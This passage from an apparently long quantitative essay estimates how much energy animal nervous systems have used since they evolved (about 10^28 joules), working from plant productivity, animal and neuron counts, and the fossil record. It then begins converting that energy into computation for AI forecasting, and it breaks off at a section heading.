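Eight billion human brains at 20 watts each use 0.16 TW, which is half of the estimate. Livestock nervous systems add about 0.07 TW if they take 1.8% of the animals' energy. That would leave 0.08 TW for the nervous systems of all wild animals. If wild animals respire around 20 TW, their nervous systems would have to run on 0.4% of their energy, a smaller share than the finback whale's.

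Wild animals are better treated separately, with people and livestock added at the end. We built the three cases below ourselves from the published figures above. There is no published total for soil and other wild land animals, so we used 1%, 5% and 20% of the power of all soil life. The lowest of these is little more than the estimate for nematodes.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean zooplankton | 5 TW | 15 TW | 20 TW |
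| Larger sea animals | 1 TW | 2.5 TW | 5 TW |
| Wild land animals | 0.5 TW | 2.5 TW | 10 TW |
| All wild animals | 6.5 TW | 20 TW | 35 TW |
| Share of net production (124 TW) | 5% | 16% | 28% |
| Nervous system's share of body energy | 2% | 5% | 8% |
| Nervous systems of wild animals | 0.13 TW | 1.0 TW | 2.8 TW |
| Nervous systems of people and livestock | 0.23 TW | 0.23 TW | 0.23 TW |
| All nervous systems | 0.4 TW | 1.2 TW | 3.0 TW |

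The middle case comes to about 10^12 watts, three to four times the simple estimate. Excluding people and livestock leaves it at about that level, which makes it easier to extend to a past that had neither. The low and high cases each combine three or four pessimistic or optimistic guesses, so the true value is more likely to lie between them than at either end, provided that the vertebrate shares are roughly right for invertebrates.

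### The ceiling and the weak point

The main strength of this method is that it sets an upper limit on the answer. Almost all the energy available to animals comes from photosynthesis. The only other source, chemical energy from rocks and hot springs, could provide at most 0.035 TW by Hoehler and colleagues' estimate. If animals burned the entire 110 TW, leaving nothing for bacteria and fungi, and all of them had nervous systems that used as large a share of their energy as those at the top of the usual vertebrate range, nervous systems would use about 9 TW. Any estimate well above that, even one based on a careful count of animals, would require either more food than the world grows or nervous systems that use a far larger share of energy than those of most vertebrates.

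The ceiling is a little uncertain, because organisms in the ocean appear to use more food than it produces. Steinberg and Landry add up the respiration of single-celled grazers, zooplankton and bacteria, and get a total between 102% and 151% of the ocean's net production. This is partly because the standard test underestimates production. It measures how much radioactive carbon ends up in plankton over 24 hours, but often detects only a third to a half of the carbon that the plankton fix, and misses some that other organisms use within the day. But even if the ocean supplied twice as much food as the usual figure, the 110 TW would rise only to about 170 TW, and the ceiling for nervous systems from 9 TW to 14 TW.

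There is no such limit on how low the answer can be, at least for wild animals. In the middle case, zooplankton and land animals account for 17.5 of the 20 TW, and nearly all of them are invertebrates. If their nervous systems used 1% of their energy instead of 5%, the figure for wild animals would drop from 1.0 TW to 0.3. A good measurement of how much energy a copepod's nervous system uses could therefore cut the estimate by two-thirds, while better measurements of plant growth would hardly change it.

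## Working up from counts of animals and neurons

The other way to estimate the power used by today's nervous systems is to multiply the number of animals by the number of neurons in each and the power one neuron uses. The result should be close to the 1.2 TW estimated by following plant growth up the food chain. Counts of animals and neurons don't depend on estimates of plant growth, so a large disagreement would mean that at least one of the estimates is wrong. Each kind of animal needs its own calculation, because a roundworm can have about 300 neurons and a person has 86 billion.

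### How many animals there are

The total of 4.4 × 10^20 soil nematodes is based on microscope counts of nematodes from the top 15 centimetres of soil. Van den Hoogen and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict local nematode density from 73 maps of climate, soil, vegetation and other conditions, then added up its predictions for the whole land surface. The model explained only 43% of the variation at sites held back from training. Errors at individual sites partly cancel in a global sum, and the researchers estimated the uncertainty of the total at about 15%.

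The true uncertainty is probably larger. The usual methods recover less than half of the worms from some samples, and the survey left out leaf litter and deeper soil. A few samples with very high counts also strongly affect the estimate. *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020), which updates the data, reports a mean of about 2,700 worms per 100 grams of dry soil but a median of about 860.

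Arthropods are animals with jointed legs and an outer skeleton, such as insects, spiders, mites and crustaceans. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, gathered about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites, averaged them for each type of habitat and multiplied each average by the habitat's area. This gave an estimate of about 1 × 10^19 arthropods in soil, with a range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^19. More than 95% of these are mites and springtails, which are tiny. Arthropods above ground are larger but add little to the number. Most samples came from rich countries and from seasons when arthropods are plentiful, and the seasonal bias may have raised the estimate.

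*The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (Schultheiss and colleagues, 2022) combined 489 studies. It estimated from samples of leaf litter that 3 × 10^15 ants forage on the ground. Adding ants that live in trees, which researchers count by fogging the canopy with insecticide, and ants that stay in the nest brought the total to about 2 × 10^16. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, a commentary by Fayle and Klimes (2022), judged this a great improvement on earlier figures. Rosenberg and colleagues' estimate is 5 × 10^16, two and a half times as many, though its range reaches down to 1 × 10^16.

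The sea holds more arthropods than the land, but the evidence for their number is much rougher. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimated the weight of every major group of living things. Their supplement also gives numbers of individuals, rounded to the nearest power of ten, with 10^20 marine arthropods and 10^15 fish. *How many wild animals are there*, a survey of published counts on the animal-suffering website Reducing Suffering, quotes figures from 10^18 to 10^21 for copepods alone.

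The weight of the animals helps to narrow this range. Bar-On and colleagues estimated that marine arthropods contain a billion tonnes of carbon. Dividing that among 10^18 animals gives a milligram each, which is more than twice the carbon in an average ant and too much for a group made up mostly of small copepods. Dividing it among 10^20 gives a more believable 10 micrograms each. The estimates for fish are less certain. Their estimated number, 10^15, is at the top of the range of 10^13 to 10^15 that Reducing Suffering collected, and an older estimate of their total weight, by the energy researcher Vaclav Smil, was at least 17 times lower than Bar-On and colleagues'.

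### How many neurons they have

The usual adult form of the nematode *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped all of them. Shulman and Bostrom cite about 100,000 neurons for a fruit fly, 250,000 for an ant and just under a million for a honeybee, but they think most smaller insects have only a few thousand. Among vertebrates, an adult zebrafish has roughly 10 million, a mouse 71 million and a human 86 billion.

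The main weakness of this estimate is the neuron counts for small arthropods. Copepods, mites and springtails are so numerous that their neuron counts affect the total more than any other animals' do, and there is no good average for any of them. We calculated the totals below ourselves, assuming 3,000 neurons for each of these animals, in line with the smaller insects, and 10 million for the average fish.

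| Group | Animals | Neurons per animal | All neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine arthropods | 10^20 | 3,000 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | 302 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Larger land arthropods | 5 × 10^17 at most | 100,000 | 5 × 10^22 |
| Mites and springtails | 10^19 | 3,000 | 3 × 10^22 |
| Fish | 10^15 | 10 million | 10^22 |
| Humans | 8 × 10^9 | 86 billion | 7 × 10^20 |
| Total | | | 5 × 10^23 |

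Ants are among the larger land arthropods, but 20 × 10^15 of them at 250,000 neurons each have 5 × 10^21 neurons, about 1% of the total, so the disagreement about their number hardly matters. Wild mammals hardly matter either, since even a trillion of them with brains like a mouse's would have a tenth as many neurons as humanity. Segmented worms and molluscs number about 10^18 each, so they would need an average of 100,000 neurons per animal to add 10^23 neurons. Nematodes on the sea floor might matter a little more, since Bar-On and colleagues estimate that there are 10^21 nematodes in all, which would raise the nematode total to 3 × 10^23 neurons.

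Shulman and Bostrom's published total is 10^25 neurons, about 20 times higher. They took a 1952 estimate of 10^19 insects and assumed each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, which gave 10^24. They then multiplied by ten to allow for copepods, birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals. They said they were erring on the high side, and the overestimate is mainly in the number of neurons per animal. Their number of animals has held up well, since Rosenberg and colleagues found the same 10^19 seventy years after the 1952 estimate. But nearly all of those animals are mites and springtails, which are unlikely to have anything like a fruit fly's brain. If each of them has 3,000 neurons, the land total falls from 10^24 to less than 10^23.

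Our total could easily be wrong by a factor of three. If copepods and other marine arthropods average 1,000 neurons, the total drops to about 3 × 10^23, and if they average 10,000, it rises to about 1.2 × 10^24.

### What it takes to run a neuron

Dividing the human brain's 20 watts by its 86 billion neurons gives 2.3 × 10^-10 watts per neuron. *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* gives the same value as 4.8 millionths of a calorie a day. The figure covers all of the brain's energy use, including that of glia, its supporting cells. Including glia makes sense in an estimate of nervous-system energy, because they take up much of the brain's glucose and pass some of the energy on to neurons. Insect glia also appear to pass energy on, according to *In vivo autofluorescence lifetime imaging of spatial metabolic heterogeneities and learning-induced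 changes*, so a figure for insects should include them too.

The human brain's energy use per neuron is typical of the mammals that biologists have measured. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, Herculano-Houzel (2011) divided published rates of brain glucose use in awake animals by her group's counts of neurons for six species (mouse, rat, squirrel, macaque, baboon and human). The number of neurons varied 1,213-fold among these species, but the glucose used per neuron varied only 1.4-fold. By her average, 100 million neurons need about 0.6 kilocalories a day, or 2.9 × 10^-10 watts per neuron.

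This was a surprise, because many researchers had assumed that larger brains have larger neurons that use more energy. A gram of brain uses less energy in a larger animal. Karbowski (2007), in *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences*, found that a mammal brain's total energy use rises with its volume to the power of 0.86, so doubling the volume raises energy use by about 80%. Herculano-Houzel attributed the difference to the number of neurons per gram. Mouse brain has 3.0 times as many neurons per milligram as human brain, and it uses 2.9 times as much glucose. Neurons in larger brains tend to be longer, as *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* points out, but they also fire less often.

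Calculating from ATP use gives a similar answer. Rodent grey matter uses about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules of ATP per neuron per second. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* reports that one molecule of glucose yields about 31 molecules of ATP. A cell releases 4.7 × 10^-18 joules when it burns a molecule of glucose completely. Dividing the ATP use by 31 and multiplying by that energy gives 3.3 × 10^-10 watts per neuron.

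But we have good reasons not to apply this value to a copepod. All six of Herculano-Houzel's species are warm-blooded, and the smallest of their brains has more than 20,000 times as many neurons as we have assumed for a copepod. Her value is also an average over the whole brain, and a neuron in the cerebral cortex uses about 17 times as much glucose as one in the cerebellum, the region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The average works across mammals because their neurons are split between the two regions in roughly the same proportion, but worms and insects have neither region.

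There is little direct evidence of how much energy insect neurons use. In *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding*, Niven, Anderson and Laughlin (2007) estimated the energy use of single light-detecting cells from electrical recordings in the intact eyes of four species of fly. The cells used more energy in brighter light, and in darkness they used about 20% of their maximum. An insect neuron's power use can therefore vary fivefold with its activity. But a light-detecting cell in full daylight is probably a poor guide to an average neuron in a fly's brain, let alone in a mite's.

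### Testing 10^25 neurons against the food supply

If Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25 neurons each used as much power as a human neuron, they would draw 2.3 × 10^15 watts, or 2,300 TW. That is eight times what photosynthesis stores as chemical energy, and about 20 times the 110 TW left over to feed animals, fungi and other microbes. Shulman and Bostrom used the count to estimate computation and never converted it to watts, so the mismatch isn't their mistake, but an energy estimate based on their count would need a lower neuron count, lower power per neuron, or both.

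Even at the lower count of 5 × 10^23, neurons would draw about 120 TW if each used as much power as a human neuron, which is more than all the available food could supply. Small animals' neurons must therefore use much less power than ours, and their whole-body power use gives a rough estimate of how much less.

For a soil nematode, our own arithmetic runs:

- Van den Hoogen and colleagues estimate that soil nematodes respire 110 million tonnes of carbon a month in the growing season, which is 1.1 × 10^14 grams.
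- At 40,000 joules per gram, that is 4.4 × 10^18 joules a month, or 1.7 × 10^12 watts.
- Divided among 4.4 × 10^20 worms, it is 3.8 × 10^-9 watts each.

At the human rate per neuron, the worm's 302 neurons would use 7 × 10^-8 watts, 18 times what its whole body uses. The real ratio is probably higher, since the worms slow down outside the growing season. Together, the worms use 1.7 TW, near the top of the range of 0.07 to 1.8 TW estimated from their weight.

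An ant gives a similar result. Rosenberg and colleagues put the average soil ant's dry mass at 0.84 milligrams, about half of which is carbon. At 0.012 watts per gram of carbon, the average resting rate across many species, the ant uses 5 × 10^-6 watts. Its 250,000 neurons would need more than ten times that at the human rate per neuron. Ocean zooplankton use 15 TW. Divided among 10^20 animals, that gives a marine arthropod 1.5 × 10^-7 watts, less than a quarter of what 3,000 neurons would need at the human rate.

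| Animal | Whole body (watts) | Its neurons at the human rate (watts) | Watts per neuron if neurons get 5% of the body's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nematode | 3.8 × 10^-9 | 7 × 10^-8 | 6 × 10^-13 |
| Ant | 5 × 10^-6 | 6 × 10^-5 | 1 × 10^-12 |
| Marine arthropod | 1.5 × 10^-7 | 7 × 10^-7 | 2.5 × 10^-12 |

If these animals spend about 5% of their energy on their nervous systems, as many vertebrates do, each of their neurons uses roughly a hundredth of the power of a human neuron, or less. Temperature accounts for part of the difference. By the correction Mink and colleagues applied to cold-blooded animals, a neuron in soil at 10 °C should use about a seventh of the power it would at 37 °C. Most of the rest may come from having fewer synapses, which use a large part of a mammalian neuron's energy. *C. elegans* has several thousand synapses, or a couple of dozen per neuron, while many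 neurons in the human brain have about 10,000 inputs.

The food supply limits all nervous systems together to 9 TW, which allows several combinations of neuron count and power per neuron. With 5 × 10^23 neurons, the average neuron could use up to about 1.7 × 10^-11 watts, a thirteenth of the human value. With 10^25, it would have to use less than 9 × 10^-13 watts, about 1/250 of the human value. That is possible, since nematode neurons may well use less, so the food supply alone doesn't rule out 10^25 neurons. The better evidence against so many neurons is that most land arthropods are mites and springtails.

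### The total in watts

To estimate each group's power, we used the ant's value of 10^-12 watts per neuron for arthropods. We didn't use the marine arthropods' own value because it depends on the same 15 TW of zooplankton respiration as the estimate from plant growth, so agreement between the two estimates would not be evidence for either. For fish we used the human value, reduced for water at 10 °C, and for livestock we used the figure from the other method.

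| Group | Neurons | Watts per neuron | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 10^22 | 3.1 × 10^-11 | 0.31 TW |
| Marine arthropods | 3 × 10^23 | 1 × 10^-12 | 0.30 TW |
| Humans | 7 × 10^20 | 2.3 × 10^-10 | 0.16 TW |
| Soil nematodes | 1.3 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^-13 | 0.08 TW |
| Land arthropods | 8 × 10^22 | 1 × 10^-12 | 0.08 TW |
| Livestock | | | 0.07 TW |
| Total | | | 1.0 TW |

The bottom-up figure is therefore about 1 TW (10^12 watts), against 1.2 TW from plant growth. The close agreement is partly luck. The total would be 0.3 TW if marine arthropods, mites and springtails averaged 1,000 neurons, invertebrates used 2% of their energy for their nervous systems, nematodes used 0.4 TW altogether, and there were only 10^14 fish. It would be 2.9 TW if these small arthropods had 10,000 neurons each, invertebrates used 8% of their energy for their nervous systems, and fish lived at 20 °C. Neither total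 allows for error in the number of marine arthropods, and that error could be large.

Both methods also assume the 5% share borrowed from vertebrates. If that is too high for invertebrates, both estimates are too high, even if they agree. The counts do show that there are enough animals, with enough neurons, to account for the energy the food chain seems to deliver, without the neurons needing an implausible amount of power.

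The two estimates agree less well on individual groups of animals than on the total. Counting animals and neurons gives 0.30 TW for marine arthropods, while the estimate from plant growth gave 0.75 TW for ocean zooplankton. Marine arthropods may have more than the 3,000 neurons each assumed here, or their neurons may use more power than an ant's. The 0.31 TW for fish nervous systems, by contrast, seems too high. All the larger sea animals together probably burn about 2.5 TW, and 0.31 TW is 12% of that, well above the 3–8% that is usual for vertebrates. The most likely reason is that the estimate of the number of fish is too high. Bar-On and colleagues put the carbon in fish at 0.7 billion tonnes. At the average resting rate, that many fish would burn 8.4 TW, more than the food that zooplankton growth provides. Many of these fish live in deep, cold water and probably burn less than average,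 but a smaller population would also explain the discrepancy. If fish nervous systems used only 5% of the 2.5 TW, the total would fall to about 0.8 TW.

Which group is largest depends on whether one counts animals, neurons or power. Nematodes are about four-fifths of the animals in these totals, but they have only a quarter of the neurons and use 8% of the power. Marine arthropods have more than half of the neurons. They use as much power as fish, which have only 2% of the neurons, and would clearly use more if the fish estimate were lowered. An estimate of computation that treats every neuron alike therefore depends mostly on copepods and nematodes, while an estimate of energy gives far more weight to vertebrates.

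Humans are the extreme case, with about 0.1% of the world's neurons but 16% of the power that neurons use, because each human neuron uses as much as a few hundred nematode neurons. Almost all of this power use is recent. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the human population before farming was under 10 million, and their brains would have used less than 0.0002 TW. Excluding people and livestock, the bottom-up total is about 0.8 TW, which is the figure to compare with the 1.0 TW estimated from plant growth for wild animals.

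## Extending today's figure into the past

Wild animals' nervous systems use about 0.8 TW today according to counts of animals and neurons, and about 1.0 TW according to the estimate from plant growth. If a middle value of 0.9 TW had held for 600 million years, or 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, the total would be 1.7 × 10^28 joules. The simple calculation that used 5% for both shares gave 0.3 TW, or about 6 × 10^27 joules over the same period.

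People and livestock add almost nothing to either total. If their nervous systems had used today's 0.23 TW for the last 10,000 years, they would have consumed 7 × 10^22 joules, about a hundred-thousandth of the smaller total.

Both totals assume that nervous systems are about 600 million years old and have always used as much power as they do now. The age could be wrong by 200 million years without changing either total much. The assumption of constant power is a bigger problem, because animals seem to have been far scarcer for much of that time.

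### When nervous systems began

Nerves rarely fossilise, so palaeontologists mostly look for fossils of animals whose living relatives have neurons. The oldest undisputed animal fossils, the frond-shaped rangeomorphs, are about 574 million years old. But Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, accept a recent reinterpretation in which rangeomorphs had neither muscles nor a nervous system. A better candidate for an early animal with neurons is *Auroralumina*, a relative of jellyfish and corals that lived about 560 million years ago. Burrows from about 565 million years ago may be the first evidence of moving animals, although researchers disagree about what made them. Neurons therefore almost certainly existed by 560 million years ago and may be a good deal older.

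Molecular clocks give earlier dates. Biologists compare the genes of living species and estimate how long the differences took to build up. To convert the differences into years, they need fossils that show when a group already existed and evidence of when it did not yet exist. The second kind is hard to find. Carlisle and colleagues relied on two Chinese fossil sites, Lantian and Weng'an, which are about 602 and 587 million years old. Both preserve algae in fine detail but contain no clear animals. Using the sites' ages as limits, they estimated that the eumetazoans, a group that includes jellyfish, insects and vertebrates but not sponges, originated 587–580 million years ago.

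Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, argue that the lack of clear animal fossils at Weng'an is weak evidence that animals did not yet exist. The fossils they studied from Kheseen in Mongolia are as finely preserved as those at Weng'an and include many of the same species. Nobody has found a clear animal at Kheseen either, although its rocks formed 550–526 million years ago, when animals certainly existed. Using much older sites to set the maximum age instead, they dated the eumetazoans to 709–745 million years ago.

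The Mongolian fossils are a good reason to doubt the late date but don't establish the early one. Lole Durbin and colleagues found that the estimated age of animals mostly stayed within 50 million years of whatever limit they chose. The limit stopped affecting the estimate only when they set it at a billion years or more, and the estimated age of eumetazoans was then 764 million years, give or take 75 million.

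Another complication is that comb jellies (ctenophores), gelatinous predators that swim by beating rows of tiny hairs, have neurons, while sponges have none. *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* uses groups of genes that have stayed together on chromosomes to argue that comb jellies branched off from other animals before sponges did. If so, either the ancestor of all living animals had neurons and sponges lost them, or neurons evolved twice. If sponges branched off first, neurons could have evolved once, after that split.

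The anatomy of comb jellies gives some support to the idea that nervous systems originated twice. *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution* describes a nerve net whose cells are fused into a continuous network instead of meeting at synapses. *Alternative neural systems* argues from the unusual structure of comb jellies' nervous systems that the common ancestor of living animals had no nerves.

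Jékely, Paps and Nielsen (2015) pointed out in *The phylogenetic position of ctenophores and the origin(s) of nervous systems* that comb jellies share several features with other animals, including signalling with small proteins and some of the molecules found at synapses. They also warned that errors in building family trees might have placed comb jellies too early. Gene linkages, a different kind of evidence, now support the early branch and make such an error less likely, but the shared chemistry still needs an explanation. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, the neurons of jellyfish and those of animals such as insects and vertebrates almost certainly have a common origin, while the status of comb jelly neurons remains unclear.

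This dispute hardly changes the energy total. If the ancestor of all living animals had neurons, then neurons are only 37 to 50 million years older than the eumetazoans, according to Lole Durbin and colleagues' molecular clocks. If neurons evolved twice, the estimate includes both lineages. The table shows the total we calculated for each starting date, assuming a constant 0.9 TW.

| Starting point | Million years ago | Total (joules) |
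|---|---|---|
| Oldest fossil relative of jellyfish | 560 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
| Eumetazoans, by the later clock | 584 | 1.7 × 10^28 |
| Eumetazoans, by the earlier clocks | 709–745 | 2.0–2.1 × 10^28 |
| All living animals, by the earliest clock | 814 | 2.3 × 10^28 |

The highest total is less than one and a half times the lowest. Even this difference overstates the effect of the date, because the earliest animals can't have used anything like 0.9 TW. The oceans were probably short of oxygen and food, which would have favoured small, thin animals. Lole Durbin and colleagues suggest nematodes as a modern comparison. If nervous systems existed for an extra 200 million years but used only 1% of today's power, they would add 6 × 10^25 joules, well under 1% of the total.

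### How abundant animals were

An estimate for the past, like the one for today, can start with plant growth. Geologists can estimate past photosynthesis from oxygen isotopes in sulfate preserved in ancient salt deposits. Crockford and his colleagues combined such estimates with others and calculated that living things have taken up about 10^20 tonnes of carbon since life began. Spread over 3.8 billion years, that is an average of 26 billion tonnes a year, about an eighth of today's rate of about 200 billion tonnes.

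Most of those years came before animals, so the average is a poor guide to the last 600 million. But the total suggests an upper limit for that period. Even if all 10^20 tonnes belonged to the last 600 million years, the average would be 167 billion tonnes a year, or about five-sixths of today's rate. The limit is loose because the total is a round power of ten.

The sea's productivity at each stage cannot be measured directly, but *Gigantism and Its Implications for the History of Life* concludes from many indirect sources that it has generally risen since the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. The largest increases came between the Cambrian and the Ordovician, in the Devonian, late in the age of dinosaurs, and within the last several million years. The rise may not have been steady. The late Jurassic and the Cretaceous might have been a peak for plankton, since snails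 that fed on sediment then grew to half a metre long.

A more direct record of animal abundance comes from limestone, much of which consists of shells and skeletons. In *Macroevolutionary coupling of marine biomass and biodiversity across the Phanerozoic* (2025), the Stanford palaeobiologist Pulkit Singh and his colleagues compiled data on 7,749 limestone samples from the last 541 million years. Researchers had cut each sample into slices thin enough for light to pass through, then used a microscope to estimate how much of it was skeletal material. Stanford University's *New study shows how biomass changed over 500 million years* (2025) gives these approximate results:

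| Time | Shell content of limestone |
|---|---|
| Cambrian, 540–485 million years ago | Under 10% |
| Most of the next 230 million years | Well above 20% |
| After the end-Permian extinction, about 250 million years ago | About 3% |
| Last 66 million years | Over 40% |

The pattern held when Singh and his colleagues separated the samples by water depth, latitude and setting. They also checked it against nearly 16,000 abstracts about this kind of rock, the Earth-science magazine Eos reported. Words such as "skeletal" and "fossiliferous" were more common in descriptions of rocks from times when shell content was high.

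The shell content of limestone is an imperfect guide to nervous systems. Some of the shells belonged to algae and single-celled organisms, which have no neurons. Corals, which helped to raise the recent figures, build a lot of skeleton but have only simple nerve nets. The copepods and nematodes that have most of the world's neurons today leave no shells in limestone. Using the shell record for all marine animals means assuming that animals without shells became more abundant at about the same pace as those with shells. This is plausible if both groups depended on the same growing food supply, but nobody has shown it.

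Other fossil studies have found much larger increases in energy use per animal. Knope, Heim and Payne (2014), in *500 million years of increasing body size, ecological complexity, and metabolic activity*, found that marine animals are on average about 27 times larger than in the Cambrian, and that the mean metabolic rate across genera has risen by several orders of magnitude. *The influence of the biological pump on ocean chemistry* cites case studies of snails, bivalves and the clam-like brachiopods that suggest animal metabolism rose more than tenfold over the same period.

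Multiplying the total by these increases would be a mistake, because an average across genera gives a rare whale-like animal as much weight as a copepod that exists in the trillions. Larger animals also need more food each, so the same food supply supports fewer of them. *Escargots through time* (2011) combined the sizes and numbers of fossil snails with the metabolism of living ones. It found that the average snail's energy use rose by about 150% between the late Triassic and the late Cretaceous, mainly because snails got bigger, and then remained fairly stable. This increase is per snail, and the energy used by all snails also depends on how many there were.

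Life on land started later. The earliest land plants, which had no roots or internal vessels, date from the Ordovician, 485–443 million years ago, according to *Climate windows of opportunity for plant expansion during the Phanerozoic* (Gurung, Field and colleagues, 2022). Plants with vessels appeared by the late Silurian and spread in the Devonian, 419–358 million years ago. In the paper's computer model, the land could have supported an unusually large mass of plants about 470 million years ago. But the model uses modern types of plant, so the result shows how suitable the climate was, not how much grew. *Geographic range of plants drives long-term climate change*, which uses the same vegetation model, starts only in the Triassic because plants without roots, wood or seeds would probably have been much more limited.

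Land plants now account for about half of global photosynthesis, but their late arrival makes little difference to the total energy that nervous systems have used. Land animals account for about 0.15 TW of the 0.9 TW that wild animals' nervous systems use today. Excluding land animals before 400 million years ago would lower the constant-rate total by about 6%.

Mass extinctions make even less difference, because they were short compared with 600 million years. If each of the five largest had shut down every nervous system on Earth for five million years, which is far worse than what happened, the constant-rate total would fall by only about 4%. The long periods when animals were moderately scarce affect the total far more.

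### A history in four periods

The history below is our own, based on this evidence. It starts from today's figures of 0.75 TW for nervous systems in the sea and 0.15 TW for those on land, and reduces each for earlier periods.

The reductions for the sea roughly follow the shell record. Cambrian limestone had less than a quarter of the shell content of recent limestone, and animals were probably scarcer still before the Cambrian, so we assumed 10% of today's marine power for the earliest period. We used 50% for the next period. For the age of dinosaurs, we assumed 75% because the shell record suggests a recovery followed by a gradual rise. For land animals, we used zero in the earliest period, 30% of today's power while plants were spreading, and the full amount after that.

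| Period (million years ago) | Sea | Land | Average power | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–485 | 10% | 0% | 0.08 TW | 0.3 × 10^27 |
| 485–250 | 50% | 30% | 0.42 TW | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| 250–66 | 75% | 100% | 0.71 TW | 4.1 × 10^27 |
| 66–0 | 100% | 100% | 0.90 TW | 1.9 × 10^27 |
| Total | | | 0.50 TW | 9.4 × 10^27 |

The second row, for example, covers 235 million years, or 7.4 × 10^15 seconds. Half of 0.75 TW plus 30% of 0.15 TW is 0.42 TW, and multiplying this by the time gives 3.1 × 10^27 joules.

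The total is 9.4 × 10^27 joules, about 55% of what a constant 0.9 TW would give and about 1.5 times the 6 × 10^27 joules from the simple calculation. The simple calculation used too little power for the present and too much for the distant past, and the two errors partly cancel.

A lower estimate assumes that all nervous systems used 1%, 10%, 30% and 100% of today's power in the four periods, which gives about 4 × 10^27 joules. This assumption fits if the rise in metabolism among fossil shellfish reflects a similar rise in total energy use. If animals have been about as abundant over the last 66 million years as they are now, that period alone contributes 1.9 × 10^27 joules, so the total can't be much lower.

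Animals may also have been more abundant in the past than the shell record suggests. If nervous systems used as much power as today from the Ordovician to the Permian, and 50% more than today in the age of dinosaurs, the total would be close to the constant-rate figure of 1.7 × 10^28 joules. The average power over the 600 million years was therefore probably between 25% and 100% of today's.

### Combining the uncertainties

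The estimate from plant growth is the easier one to use for an error calculation, because it is a single chain of multiplications. Its middle values are:

124 TW × 0.16 × 0.05 × 0.55 × 1.9 × 10^16 seconds = 1.0 × 10^28 joules

The numbers are the world's net plant growth, the share that wild animals burn, the share of that energy their nervous systems use, the average past power relative to today's, and the length of time. The table gives a plausible range for each and shows the distance from the middle value to either end in orders of magnitude, where 0.3 is a factor of two and 0.7 is a factor of five.

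| Input | Middle value | Range | Lower by | Higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net plant growth | 124 TW | 100–160 TW | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Share that wild animals burn | 16% | 5–28% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Nervous system's share | 5% | 1–8% | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Past power relative to today's | 55% | 25–100% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Length of time | 600 million years | 560–800 million years | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| All added together | | | 1.6 | 0.9 |

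The range for the nervous system's share starts at 1%, below the 2% used earlier for the low case, because hardly anyone has measured this share in small invertebrates.

The bottom row adds the orders of magnitude, which is the same as multiplying the factors, so it shows the combined effect if every input is at its low or high extreme. The total would be 40 times lower or 8 times higher than the middle value, a range of 2.5 × 10^26 to 8 × 10^28 joules. The upper end is about half of what the food supply would allow, because all nervous systems today can use at most 9 TW, which would come to 1.7 × 10^29 joules over 600 million years.

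But five independent guesses are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction and by the largest plausible amount. The usual way to allow for this is to add the errors in quadrature, which means squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root:

- Downwards: 0.1² + 0.5² + 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.84, and the square root is 0.92, a factor of about 8.
- Upwards: 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.19, and the square root is 0.44, a factor of just under 3.

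This gives a range from about 1.2 × 10^27 to 2.7 × 10^28 joules. The top of the range is a little over 20 times the bottom, while the extremes differ by a factor of more than 300. The input ranges are judgements, and treating the two directions separately is an approximation, so this isn't a formal confidence interval.

The nervous system's share of an animal's energy is the largest source of error on the low side, accounting for 0.49 of the 0.84. If measurements on copepods and other small invertebrates confirmed the 5% share, the low end would rise from 1.2 × 10^27 to about 2.6 × 10^27 joules. On the high side, the largest source of error is how abundant animals were in the past.

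Adding errors in quadrature is valid only if they are independent, and some of these are linked. Two of the links make the estimate a little more reliable than it looks. The zooplankton figure doesn't depend on plant growth, so if plant growth were higher than 124 TW, zooplankton would burn a smaller share of it and the result would barely change. An earlier start for nervous systems would lower their average power, since it would add a long period when animals were few and tiny.

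The four-period history also assumes that nervous systems have always taken the same share of an animal's energy. If invertebrates today spend only 1% on their nervous systems, early animals with simple nerve nets may have spent even less. The two errors would then be linked, and correcting both would lower the total. Adding them directly (0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0 orders of magnitude) and combining the sum with the other errors in quadrature gives 1.12 orders of magnitude, a factor of 13. This would put the low end at about 8 × 10^26 joules.

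Averaging the two estimates of present-day power wouldn't reduce the error much, because both rely on the 5% share.

The nervous systems of all wild animals since the first neurons have used about 10^28 joules in total, probably between 10^27 and 3 × 10^28. This range applies only to that accounting boundary. Totals for the narrowest and widest boundaries differ by 13 orders of magnitude, but the error calculation should exclude this difference because it comes from the choice of what to count, and no measurement of copepods or ancient seas could reduce it.

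## Converting energy into computation

Wild animals' nervous systems have used about 10^28 joules since the first neurons evolved, but AI forecasters usually want a total in FLOP. Converting joules to FLOP requires assuming how many FLOP are equivalent to the work a nervous system does with each joule. The two best-known estimates of evolution's computation avoid this assumption by multiplying a number of neurons or animals by an assumed rate of computation for each and by a length of time. Later estimates start from energy, which can also be used to check the earlier ones.

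### Shulman and Bostrom's range

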